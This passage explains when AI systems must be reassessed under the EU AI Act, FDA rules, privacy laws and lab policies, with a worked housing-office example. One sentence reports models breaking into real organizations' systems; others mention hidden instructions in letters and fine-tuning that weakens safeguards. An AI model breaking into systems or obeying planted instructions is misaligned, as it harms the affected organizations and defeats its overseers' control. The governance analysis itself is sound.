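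The office can't do this when the assistant writes freely to a clerk, because the possible answers are endless. It has to rely on tests and on reading a sample of real questions and what people do with the answers. The diagram won't show a change in use. The arrow from the assistant to a clerk stands for answers about policy in week 2, and by week 14 the same arrow also stands for advice on who should get a home.

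## Which changes do existing rules say require a new assessment?

By week 14 the housing assistant advises on who should get a home, although the office's diagram looks the same. Lawmakers and regulators have had to decide which changes like this make an earlier assessment out of date. Some rules depend on what changed, some on whether the risk changed, and some on how much time has passed. They also differ on who decides, how soon the new assessment is due and which changes are exempt.

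### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change to a system after its release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also have at least one of these results:

- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight.
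- It modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A high-risk system then counts as new and needs another conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires this even if the same organization continues to use the system.

A change of purpose is often easy to recognize. If a bank turns a tool for assessing loan applicants into one for choosing branch managers, the tool has moved from one use listed in Annex III to another. CERRE thinks people can assume that such a move is substantial, but finds it less clear whether expanding a purpose within a single listed use is substantial too.

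Effects on compliance are harder to judge, because almost any update has some effect on accuracy. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a change that "may affect" compliance is enough to require a new assessment, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The definition covers only changes that do affect compliance, and it should prevail, because recitals explain a law but don't add duties to it. CERRE suggests that regulators look for new functions that bring new or greater risks, or for significant effects on performance, including bias and robustness.

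The idea comes from EU product-safety law. As CERRE summarizes the Commission's guide to that law, a modification is substantial if it goes beyond what the first risk assessment covered, adds a hazard or increases an existing risk, and requires extra safeguards. The manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on anything the modification doesn't affect. This can save a lot of work when someone adds a separate function, but less when a vendor replaces a language model, because the new model may answer every question differently.

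Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release, provided that the provider planned the changes in the initial assessment and documented them. For example, a system that marks school essays might adjust to teachers' corrections. Its provider could assess how far the marks may move and stop the learning at that limit.

CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice. A broad initial assessment takes more work but leaves fewer changes to reassess later. A provider could abuse this by writing that it may replace the model at any time and then arguing that it had foreseen every replacement. Recital 128 suggests that this argument would fail for learning systems, because it requires the provider to have assessed the changes as well as determined them.

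The provider usually decides alone whether its update is substantial. For most uses in Annex III, including employment, education and public benefits, the provider also carries out any new conformity assessment under Article 43(2), without an outside body. Authorities can check afterwards.

### When someone else makes the change

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a customer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider.

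An amendment in July 2026 made this duty more specific. The original provider must supply adequate technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing, wherever these are relevant. It can now be fined for failing to help. (A provider that clearly ruled out high-risk uses is still exempt.)

However, CERRE finds no direct duty on customers to tell the original provider when they modify an AI system. A provider with thousands of customers may not know that one of them has turned its chat system into a hiring tool, so it may be unable to warn that customer about a weakness it discovers later.

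General-purpose models have a separate test. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a company that modifies a model using a third of the computing power that went into the original can become the provider of a new model. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to risk, because a little extra training can weaken a model's safeguards while using a tiny fraction of that amount.

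### When the EU rules begin to apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed its rules for high-risk AI. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonized standard for the Act, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the others.

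Guidance on substantial modification is also missing. In June 2026, CERRE described it as forthcoming. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's review of that summer's new guidance, covers high-risk classification, general-purpose models and transparency, but not modification.

The Omnibus exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use when the rules begin to apply, until the system's design changes significantly. The Act's recitals equate such a change with a substantial modification. An employer that starts using a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding working systems, but it also gives them a reason to keep an old model when a safer one is available.

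Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the housing office's week 14 fell in the summer of 2027, the office could have three years to comply. It could have much less time if the vendor replaced the model in 2028 and the change counted as significant.

### Testing the definition on a recruitment tool

CERRE tests the definition on an imaginary retailer that buys a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs against a set list of skills. Later, the retailer's HR department also uses the system to evaluate employees for promotion. The department also adds performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or validate the model, and a feature that analyzes videos of candidates. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate it. The retailer would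 then become the provider.

The answer is less clear when only one thing changes. Suppose the retailer uses the tool only for outside applicants, but extends it from entry-level jobs to every job it advertises. The new use is still recruitment, and the software is the same. CERRE leaves this case open, but there is a good argument that the change is substantial, because the vendor assessed the tool for entry-level shop jobs, and testing it on applicants for shelf-stacking jobs gives little evidence of how well it ranks accountants.

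In another variant, HR regularly retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly change how well it works for different groups. If the provider planned the retraining and set limits on its effects, the change is exempt. Otherwise, whether a new assessment is required depends on how large the effects are, which the retailer will know only if it measures accuracy separately for each group.

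HR can also change the results without retraining anything. In CERRE's example, HR uses settings the vendor provides to adjust the weights in the score and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply. With the old cut-off, 50 men and 40 women reach the shortlist, so the women's success rate is 80% of the men's. With the lower one, 150 men and 90 women do, so the figure falls to 60% even though more women get through. The vendor clearly expected customers to use the settings, but it may never have tested this combination. It could avoid the problem by limiting customers to settings within the range it has assessed.

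Finally, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool, and accuracy changes significantly. CERRE's answer again depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the replacement. If the assessment did not, the change seems to meet the definition, and the vendor has to do the new assessment because it made the change. Even an improvement in overall accuracy could count, since the new model might rank older applicants less accurately than the old one.

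### When the changed system is not the one that gets worse

Unlike the recruitment tool, CERRE's hospital example involves four systems, from different vendors, that pass information to one another. One rates patients' surgical risk, and its rating influences both the ward's alarm system and a system that suggests how much anaesthetic to give. The alarm system's estimates feed the fourth system, which helps to allocate intensive care beds and decide who can go home. An update to the risk-rating system can therefore make the alarm system respond later, and can also affect a patient's anaesthetic and when she leaves the hospital.

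The update follows a plan that the vendor declared in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. Nobody has changed the other three systems, so the definition doesn't cover them either. All four vendors could comply with the rules on modification while the hospital's care became less safe.

Two other articles of the EU AI Act may help. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release and, where relevant, to analyze how they interact with other AI systems. Article 25(4) requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. But the vendors in this example may have no contract with one another, since the hospital's own information system connects their products. The hospital may be the only organization that knows about every connection, so it is best placed to ask for notice of updates and check their effects.

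Small updates can add up in a similar way. Suppose a vendor treats any drop in accuracy of less than two percentage points as routine, and six successive updates each make its hiring tool 1.5 points less accurate for applicants over 50. Each update passes when the vendor compares it with the previous version, but the total drop is nine points. If the vendor had compared each version with the one it originally assessed, the second update would have failed.

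CERRE suggests periodically checking whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it warns that this would add to providers' work. It generally wants routine updates to stay outside the rules so that providers are not discouraged from improving their systems. CERRE's corporate supporters would benefit from light regulation, but the proposal is reasonable because one comparison with the original version every six months takes far less work than a new conformity assessment for every update.

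The definition also leaves out cases where nothing changes but the original assessment turns out to be wrong, as with TraceTogether and the police. A provider would still have to correct a system that breaks the rules, even if it hasn't been modified. The Omnibus has a broader rule for investigations that the EU's AI Office closes after accepting a company's promises. The Office may reopen an investigation if the facts change materially, the company breaks its promises, or the decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information from the company.

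### Change control plans for medical devices

The manufacturer of a medical device normally needs new authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that improves with new data, this could mean applying again every few months. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

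The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, divides a plan into three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists the changes the maker intends to make.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test each new version and release it, including the results a version must achieve.
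- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, and wants to retrain it on images from new makes of scanner. Its plan might require every new version to find at least 92% of the strokes in 1,000 scans kept out of training, and to do no worse than the current version on any make of scanner. If a new version finds 95% overall but only 85% on one older make, where the current version finds 90%, the company can't release it under the plan, even though it does better overall than the current version.

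This suits evolving systems because the regulator does one review of the method for changing the device, instead of reviewing every result. The company can correct a known weakness within weeks. It must also choose its pass mark before it sees the scores, which gives patients some protection against a company that wants to call every update an improvement.

The method works only for changes that a maker can describe and test in advance. The FDA expects changes under a plan to keep the device within its intended use, so the stroke software's plan couldn't add tumor detection. The housing office could write a similar plan for replacing the model that chooses between its two fixed letters, because it can check every kind of output. It would struggle to write a convincing plan for the assistant's free-text answers, because it can't list every way the next model might respond to a question.

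An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorized it in February 2020 with a plan for future changes, almost three years before Congress wrote such plans into law. This shows that a regulator can approve future changes in practice, though one product can't show how widely makers use these plans.

The plans also differ from the EU's exception in who reviews them. An FDA reviewer can reject a plan that is too vague, whereas the vendor of a hiring tool in the EU usually does the initial review itself.

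### Privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an impact assessment before an organization uses personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk. Under Article 35(11), the organization must, where necessary, review whether it is using the data in line with that assessment, at least when the risk changes. The organization decides for itself when the risk has changed, and the article sets no deadline for the review.

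This trigger is broader than substantial modification because the system doesn't have to change. If criminals begin sending housing offices letters with hidden instructions, the risk to applicants' files rises even in an office that has changed nothing. Its weakness is that an organization has to notice a change in risk before it has reviewed the risk. Case files in week 5 are an obvious reason for a review, but an organization could easily miss that clerks have gradually stopped checking the assistant's answers.

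Under section 7155 of the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations (2026), a business must assess certain risky uses of personal information before it starts them, and review each assessment at least every three years. After a material change, it must update the assessment as soon as feasible and within 45 calendar days. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

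Under Section 7155, a change is material if it creates new harms to privacy, makes known ones more likely or more serious, or weakens the safeguards. The section makes no exception for changes the business planned. Its examples include a new purpose and risks that consumers raise, such as when many of them complain. Complaints are useful because the people affected may notice a problem before the business does.

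The 45-day deadline was a compromise. An earlier draft required an immediate update, according to National Law Review's *California’s Privacy Regulator Had a Busy November, Risk Assessment Edition*. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) lists the move to 45 days among the changes the agency made in response to public comments and further consideration. A business needs time to find out what a change has done, but until it finishes, people may be exposed to a risk nobody has assessed.

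A fast prototype can change a lot in 45 days. Suppose a private landlord covered by the rules built the same assistant and gave it applicants' files in week 5. The update could be due as late as week 11. By then the vendor would have replaced the model and the assistant would be sending email, so an assessment of the week 5 version would be out of date.

The agency also dropped a proposal to treat a loss of benefits as a material change. This saves businesses some work, but it fits poorly with the assessments' stated goal of restricting or prohibiting uses whose privacy risks outweigh their benefits. If a shop's fraud detector stops catching fraud but still records every customer's movements, the privacy risk is unchanged and the benefit that justified it is gone. The shop might not have to reassess the detector until the three-year review.

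Someone with the authority to help decide whether the business goes ahead must review and approve the assessment. The business must keep the original and every update for as long as the use continues, or for five years after completing the assessment, whichever is longer. These records preserve the original baseline for comparison, which can otherwise be lost when changes are gradual.

### Colorado's repealed law

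In 2024, Colorado passed a law with a stricter timetable for organizations that use AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, but repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. The law would have required these organizations to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of an "intentional and substantial modification", meaning a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Like the EU's rules, it made an exception for systems that kept learning in ways the organization had planned and assessed.

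Supporters wanted to protect people from discrimination that is hard for them to detect. If software ranks a tenant's application low, she may never learn how it did so, and so can't easily ask for a review. A yearly assessment would also have caught gradual changes that nobody considered a modification.

Critics feared high costs for companies and a different set of rules in every state. Governor Jared Polis had raised similar concerns about innovation when he signed the law in 2024. A yearly assessment of a simple, unchanged tool may well find nothing new, so reviews of stable tools could be shorter. Companies would still have reason to reassess a tool after a change that creates a new risk of discrimination.

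### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions. The assessment is a questionnaire about topics such as the system's purpose, its data and the people it affects. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels.

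The government advises departments to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design stage, then again before the system goes into use, to confirm that the answers still describe what they built. This suits prototypes because it allows for changes to the design. Afterwards, departments must review and update the assessment on a schedule and when the system's functions or scope change.

Level II ends at a score of 50%, and at level III a person must make the final decision. If a department adds a function that raises a system's score from 48% to 54%, the department can no longer let the system decide alone.

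However, the score depends on the department's own answers. The housing office isn't a federal department, but if it used the questionnaire, the case files in week 5 and the draft recommendations in week 14 would clearly change its answers. The vendor's new model in week 8 might not, because its functions and scope would look the same on the form. The scheduled review might catch that change, but perhaps months later.

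### Retesting the most capable models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories assess systemic risks, meaning risks of harm on a very large scale, and report their results to the AI Office.

Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a developer must update this report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The grounds include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, changes in how people use the model, serious incidents, and better testing methods. Better testing methods can require a developer to reassess a model even when neither the model nor its use has changed. The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with different scaffolds showed that a low score may only mean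 that the testers did not try hard enough.

If the developer changes the model deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed. The Code also calls for lighter tests during development, at points the developer sets in advance using measures such as time or computing power.

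Developers make the first judgment here too, so it matters who within the company is responsible for it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyzes a commitment to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks. Developers must describe this division in their safety frameworks and give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power. Without this, an engineer could notice that a new tool had made a model more dangerous but find no one with the authority to order a test.

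Some companies have set numerical triggers. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for gains in efficiency, so doubling both counts as a fourfold increase. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

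Both companies have since revised these policies, but choosing a threshold remains difficult. A fourfold increase would have triggered a full assessment at Anthropic but no test at Google DeepMind, and neither company knew at what level a model becomes dangerous. Even so, a fixed number has an advantage over a general duty to look for material changes, because staff under pressure to release a model can't easily argue about whether the model has reached it.

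### Have these rules prompted any reviews?

There is little evidence yet that legal triggers work, mainly because several of the rules are so new. The EU's high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, and Colorado's law never took effect. In California, businesses must report by 1 April 2028 how many assessments they conducted or updated in 2026 and 2027. They report a combined total of new and updated assessments, so the figures won't show how many assessments a material change prompted. The agency can demand the full reports within 30 days, and comparing a sample of them with the systems in use would be a much better test of whether the triggers work.

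According to Australia's review of medical scribes, some suppliers may never have considered whether the existing rules covered their products. A rule that relies on suppliers to judge when a new assessment is needed can fail because they don't know the rule exists, or because they see a new feature as a small improvement.

Serious incidents prompt reviews. Anthropic reassessed its models' behavior after finding that they had broken into real organizations' systems. Public accounts don't show whether the Code of Practice played any part, and the company had strong reasons to investigate anyway. The main reason for having a trigger is to prompt a new assessment before anything goes wrong, and it is harder to show that a rule has done that.

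### The rules compared

| Rule | What triggers a review | Who decides first | Deadline | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or modifies the purpose | The provider, or whoever makes the change | Before the modified system goes into use | Changes planned in the initial assessment |
| US medical device rules | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The maker, then the FDA | Before release | Changes made under an approved plan |
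| GDPR, Article 35(11) | A change in risk | The organization responsible for the data | None set | Applies only "where necessary" |
| California privacy rules | New or greater harm to privacy, or weaker safeguards; also every three years | The business | Within 45 days of the change | None for planned changes |
| Colorado's 2024 law (repealed) | A deliberate change that creates a new risk of discrimination; also every year | The organization using the system | Within 90 days of the change | Planned learning |
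| Canada's directive | A change in functions or scope; also on a schedule | The federal department | No fixed number of days | None for planned changes |
| EU Code of Practice | Anything that materially undermines the case for accepting the risks; also every six months for the most capable models | The developer | Before release, if the change is deliberate | No six-monthly update for unchanged models |

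## How should a team decide when to reassess?

Most of these rules leave the first judgment about a change to the organization running the system, so the housing office needs its own plan for reassessing the assistant. It could review by calendar, on fixed dates, whether or not anything has changed. It could review by trigger, after an event or measurement named in advance. Or it could set gates between stages, such as prototype and pilot, that a project may pass only after a review.

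If a team reassesses only on a fixed schedule, a change can run for months before anyone looks at it. Triggers miss anything nobody thought to monitor. Gates work only for changes the office controls, and they delay harmless changes as well as dangerous ones.

### How long a change goes unassessed

If changes arrive evenly through the year and the office reviews the assistant every T weeks, each change waits between 0 and T weeks for the next review. The average wait is T/2 weeks, which is 26 weeks for an annual review and 6.5 weeks for a quarterly one.

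Now add triggers. Let d be the share of changes that the triggers catch, and r the number of weeks from such a change to the end of its review. The other changes, a share of 1 − d, wait for the next calendar review. The average wait, W, is then about:

W ≈ d · r + (1 − d) · T/2

If triggers catch 80% of changes, each review takes a week and the calendar review is annual, W is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 26, or 6 weeks. Catching 90% of changes would cut W to 3.5 weeks, while halving the time each triggered review takes would cut it only to 5.6 weeks. This office should therefore work on noticing more changes before it works on reviewing them faster.

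The formula assumes that a calendar review finds every change the triggers missed. If each review finds a given missed change with probability c, the average wait for those changes rises from T/2 to T/2 + T · (1 − c)/c. When c is one half, the average wait is 1.5 times T, or 78 weeks with an annual review.

The assistant changes at irregular intervals, so it is better to count directly how long each change waits for review. In the table, annual reviews fall in week 52 and quarterly ones in weeks 13 and 26. The triggers catch every change except the vendor's new model, and the office reviews each change they catch within a week.

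| Change | Annual | Quarterly | Annual with triggers | Quarterly with triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 3: 60 staff | 49 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Week 5: case files | 47 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Week 8: new model | 44 | 5 | 44 | 5 |
| Week 10: email | 42 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Week 14: draft recommendations | 38 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Average wait in weeks | 44 | 7.6 | 9.6 | 1.8 |

With an annual review, the average wait for a test is much longer here than the 26 weeks the formula gives, because prototypes change most when they are new. Triggers reduce the average to 9.6 weeks, but one model still runs for 44 weeks without a test.

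The office could also hold its four first-year reviews in weeks 4, 8, 16 and 32. Without any triggers, the five changes would wait 2.4 weeks on average if the new model arrived just before the week 8 review, and 4 weeks if it arrived just after. Both waits are shorter than the 7.6 weeks under a quarterly schedule, which has the same number of reviews. But these dates happen to suit this example, and a change in week 33 would wait much longer than it would with quarterly reviews.

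A week's delay also matters more for some changes than for others. If the office handles 50 applications a week, the draft recommendations would affect 600 households in the 12 weeks before a quarterly review.

### What false alarms cost

Over a year, a busy team might make 100 changes to a prototype, counting every reworded instruction and new document template. Suppose 95 of them are harmless. If the triggers flag 10% of those, the office does 9.5 unnecessary reviews. At 16 hours each, or a day's work for two people, the reviews take 152 hours.

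If the triggers also catch four of the five harmful changes, those reviews take another 64 hours. The total is then 216 hours, most of it spent on harmless changes. Reviewing all 100 changes would take 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks. If more sensitive triggers flagged 30% of the harmless changes, reviewing those alone would take 456 hours.

A small office therefore can't afford triggers that react to everything, unless it makes a false alarm much cheaper than 16 hours.

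### Writing a trigger

Memorandum M-25-21, which has governed US federal agencies' use of AI since April 2025, contains a useful definition of a material change. In it, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) calls a change to the software, or to the context in which people use it, a significant modification if it alters the system's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. The housing office can apply this definition by asking whether someone who relied on the old assessment would now be misled.

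A team can decide to reassess only after someone notices that something has changed. A trigger for reassessment, such as a new log entry or a number passing a limit, therefore has to be observable by someone who hasn't yet done the review. It should also test one assumption in the risk register, so that whoever sees it knows which part of the assessment to reopen. A named person has to watch for each trigger, and a default action should follow if nobody completes the review in time.

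For the assistant as it stood in week 2, the office might write these:

| Assumption | Trigger | Owner | Default after five working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five trained clerks use the assistant | It has more than ten accounts | Office manager | The newest accounts expire |
| It can read only the policy folder | A weekly check of its login finds access to anything else | IT department | IT removes the extra access |
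| It runs on the model the office tested | The vendor announces a change, or a weekly test gives a different answer | Developer | The assistant shows matching policy pages without writing an answer |
| Staff ask only about policy | Two of 50 questions sampled in a week concern one person's case | Senior clerk | IT suspends the assistant |

Even one question about a person's case breaks the last assumption, but a limit of two avoids a review over one clerk's slip. If one question in 20 concerns a person's case, a weekly random sample of 50 will contain at least two about 72% of the time, and the chance of triggering a review within two weeks is about 92%. If only one in 100 does, the weekly chance is about 9%, so the team will detect a new habit in the office much sooner than a rare misuse with this trigger.

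The default matters because reviews are easy to postpone. Without a default, the changed system keeps running, and the people who want the change have no reason to hurry the review. OMB set a firm default for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It gave agencies 365 days to put the required safeguards in place, after which they had to safely stop using any system without them.

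FedScoop, a news site about government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline of 3 April 2026. According to its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that didn't meet the requirements. A few agencies appeared to have missed the deadline entirely, and the Environmental Protection Agency was still using a high-impact system that didn't meet all of them. A default is weak if it depends on a reluctant official to switch a system off. The housing office could instead set an expiry date when it creates each account, so that access ends if nobody acts.

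Stopping the assistant can also do harm if families are waiting and clerks no longer remember where to find the rules. The UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) suggests in its interactive version of the government's risk toolkit that teams prepare ways to bypass an AI system and keep backups. The assistant's backup could be the policy folder with a good index, which clerks would need to use now and then to stay in practice.

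### When the vendor makes the change

A contract can give the office warning of the new model in week 8 and time to test it. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has written terms for contracts that involve large language models. The terms take effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

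Under these terms, a contractor that replaces a model must make reasonable efforts to let the customer try the new one while the old one is still available. Zava (2026) explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the trial lasts at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If a clerk needs three minutes to check each answer, the housing office could rerun its 300 policy questions in 15 hours, so it would have time to assess the new model before the switch.

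If a material change makes an existing model less accurate or weakens its safeguards, the contractor must notify the customer within seven days. But the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, which could be months after it happened. GSA's June draft had called for at least 30 days' notice of planned material changes, according to the law firm Venable (2026).

Many customers buy through a reseller that doesn't control the model. The reseller only has to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the successor. On 30 September 2026, for example, Anthropic told developers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. A customer whose reseller took all five business days to pass on the notice would have had 54 days. Zava points out that OpenAI had scheduled its own evaluation tools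 to close on 30 November too, so a team might have to rebuild its tests just when it needed them. The housing office can avoid this by keeping its test questions and the correct answers in an ordinary file.

GSA's terms also let the government run automated tests on the system as its staff use it, which is more informative than a vendor's demonstration.

A city housing office has much less bargaining power than the US government, so it may get none of these terms. It can still ask the assistant the same 30 questions every Monday and compare the answers with those on record. If a new model changes 5% of answers, 30 well-varied questions have about a 79% chance of catching at least one change. The office should compare the substance of the answers, such as the income limit quoted, rather than the wording, because a model may word the same answer differently each time. It should also replace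 some of the questions regularly, since 30 questions that miss a change this week will probably miss it next week too.

If this test had caught the new model within a week, all five changes would have waited one week, even with an annual calendar.

### When each change is too small to notice

The office should measure changes against the original assessment, as with the hiring tool that lost 1.5 points of accuracy at each update. Suppose it reviews the assistant whenever the number of users doubles, and the number rises from 5 to 9, then to 17, 33 and 60. No step doubles the previous figure, but 17 is more than double the original 5, so the office would review the assistant at that point.

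The baseline should move only when the office completes a full assessment. If it moved after every brief check, a team could go from 5 users to 60 in small steps without a full assessment.

Other changes can't be added up in this way because they have no common unit. But a new letter template, a longer summary and a busier reviewer may together mean that nobody reads the letters properly before they go out. The office could do a full review after every 20 changes that didn't trigger one, or at the next quarterly date, whichever comes first. The number 20 is arbitrary, and the office should lower it if those reviews keep finding problems. In a plan that already has triggers, scheduled reviews are most useful for this purpose, because they make someone look at the whole system and not only at the latest change.

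### A screening form and a partial review

The office can make false alarms cheaper by asking a few factual questions about each change before deciding whether to review it. The person making the change should be able to answer them in ten minutes, comparing the system with the last full assessment:

1. Can the system read anything new?
2. Can it send or change anything new, or do so with less approval?
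3. Has anyone changed the model, its instructions or a safeguard?
4. Are there new groups of users or affected people, or twice as many users?
5. Does anyone use its answers for a decision that the assessment doesn't mention?
6. Do people spend less time checking each answer?

If every answer is no, the office records the change and goes ahead. Any yes normally leads to a partial review, in which a colleague reopens only the hazards that depend on the broken assumption. The colleague also asks who uses the affected output, because a change that is harmless in one place can cause problems elsewhere. A full review follows if the change affects a hazard that could kill or seriously injure someone, adds a new kind of decision, or makes the colleague doubt an assumption that had seemed unaffected.

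Under this system, the extra users in week 3 and the new model in week 8 would need partial reviews. The case files in week 5 and email in week 10 would need full reviews, because either could help expose the address of someone who has fled violence. The draft recommendations in week 14 would also need a full review, because they add a new kind of decision. If a partial review takes four hours, the five reviews would take 56 hours, compared with 80 if all five were full.

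The saving over a year is larger. Filling in 100 forms takes about 17 hours. If partial reviews are enough for the 9.5 false alarms, those reviews take 38 hours. Full reviews of four harmful changes take another 64. The total is then about 119 hours instead of 216.

OMB similarly tells agencies to streamline approvals for uses that are closely related in context and have substantially similar risks. But two uses can look alike to the people who want both. Summarizing an application and recommending a decision on it use the same files and screen, yet only the recommendation gives the clerk a proposed decision. The form therefore has a separate question about decisions.

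### Teams that avoid declaring a change

A developer who knows that reassessment will delay the release by a week has a reason to say it isn't needed. Similar incentives may have influenced US agencies before their April deadline to meet requirements for high-impact AI. FedScoop found that the Department of Energy had reclassified two tools, including Microsoft 365 Copilot at a national laboratory, from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment.

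These moves may have been legitimate. An office assistant may well have been misclassified, and OMB wanted agencies to withdraw systems that lack safeguards. Outsiders will find it hard to tell an honest correction from an evasion by reading a published list. But agencies must publish summaries of their decisions that a use on OMB's list isn't actually high-impact, so outsiders can at least ask about those decisions.

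A later dispute shows how much can depend on the high-impact label. On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, advised other agencies on applying M-25-21, which was still the governing policy. OPM thought "overly cautious" agencies were treating all AI in hiring as high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM concluded that tools for evaluating applicants usually aren't high-impact. OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, the AI's output isn't the principal basis for the decision.

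Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-society group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this conclusion. He argued that a tool for summarizing and recommending candidates can strongly influence who gets a job, and that agencies could now use one without the required safeguards.

OPM's reasoning is sound for an official who does all that work. But the official may do less of it after the agency chooses the label, like the housing clerk who eventually has only 90 seconds per draft. An organization that exempts a system because people review its output should therefore tie a reassessment trigger to a measure of that review, such as the median time per draft or the share of drafts that clerks change.

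The form can also make evasion harder because the developer has to report what the system can now read, which IT can check, rather than whether the change is "material", which the developer could argue about. Someone outside the project should decide what the answers mean. OMB similarly requires an independent reviewer who took no part in developing the system, and a signature from the person who accepts the risk.

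Spot checks are unlikely to catch a harmful change that the triggers miss. In the example with 100 changes, the triggers leave about 86 unflagged, one of them harmful, and a random check of ten has about a 12% chance of including it. Spot checks are better at finding a team that habitually answers no, since ten forms are likely to include several false answers. Most of all, the office should limit the work that follows a yes, because a developer has far less reason to hide a change if declaring it usually means a four-hour conversation.

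### Gates between stages

A gate requires a review before a change is made, so it can reduce the unassessed time to zero for changes the office makes itself. In the housing example, four of the five changes could go through gates. With quarterly reviews to catch the fifth, the new model, the average unassessed time would be one week per change, all of it due to the model. But if each of the four gate reviews took a week, staff could wait up to four weeks longer in total for functions they wanted.

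A gate also lets a team learn from a small trial before it does all the work that a finished system needs. OMB exempts pilot programs from its minimum practices for high-impact AI, such as testing before deployment and a full impact assessment, on four conditions:

- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer certifies that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
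- Where possible, people who may interact with the AI get enough notice to make an informed choice, and can opt in or out.
- The agency still applies the minimum practices where practicable.

This is a sensible arrangement for a prototype, because some of the evidence needed to assess it well comes only from use. Its weakness is that "limited" has no number attached. OMB is stricter about waivers, which excuse a system from particular safeguards. The chief AI officer must recertify each waiver every year and reassess it if the conditions of use change significantly. A pilot's certification should have an end date too. If the housing office approved "five clerks, policy documents only, until the end of week 8", everyone could see that opening the assistant to 60 staff in week 3 went beyond the pilot.

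The condition about opting out also has a gap. A woman whose case file the assistant summarizes never interacts with it, so on a narrow reading she gets no notice and no choice, even though she has the most to lose. A housing office that adopts these conditions should extend this one to anyone whose file or application the pilot uses.

The UK government takes a looser approach in its September 2026 toolkit. It tells teams to reassess risks "as required", and suggests doing so after the alpha and beta releases and when someone updates the underlying model. It also says they should monitor the service continuously once it is live. This gives a team useful dates for its plan, but no condition it has to meet before moving on.

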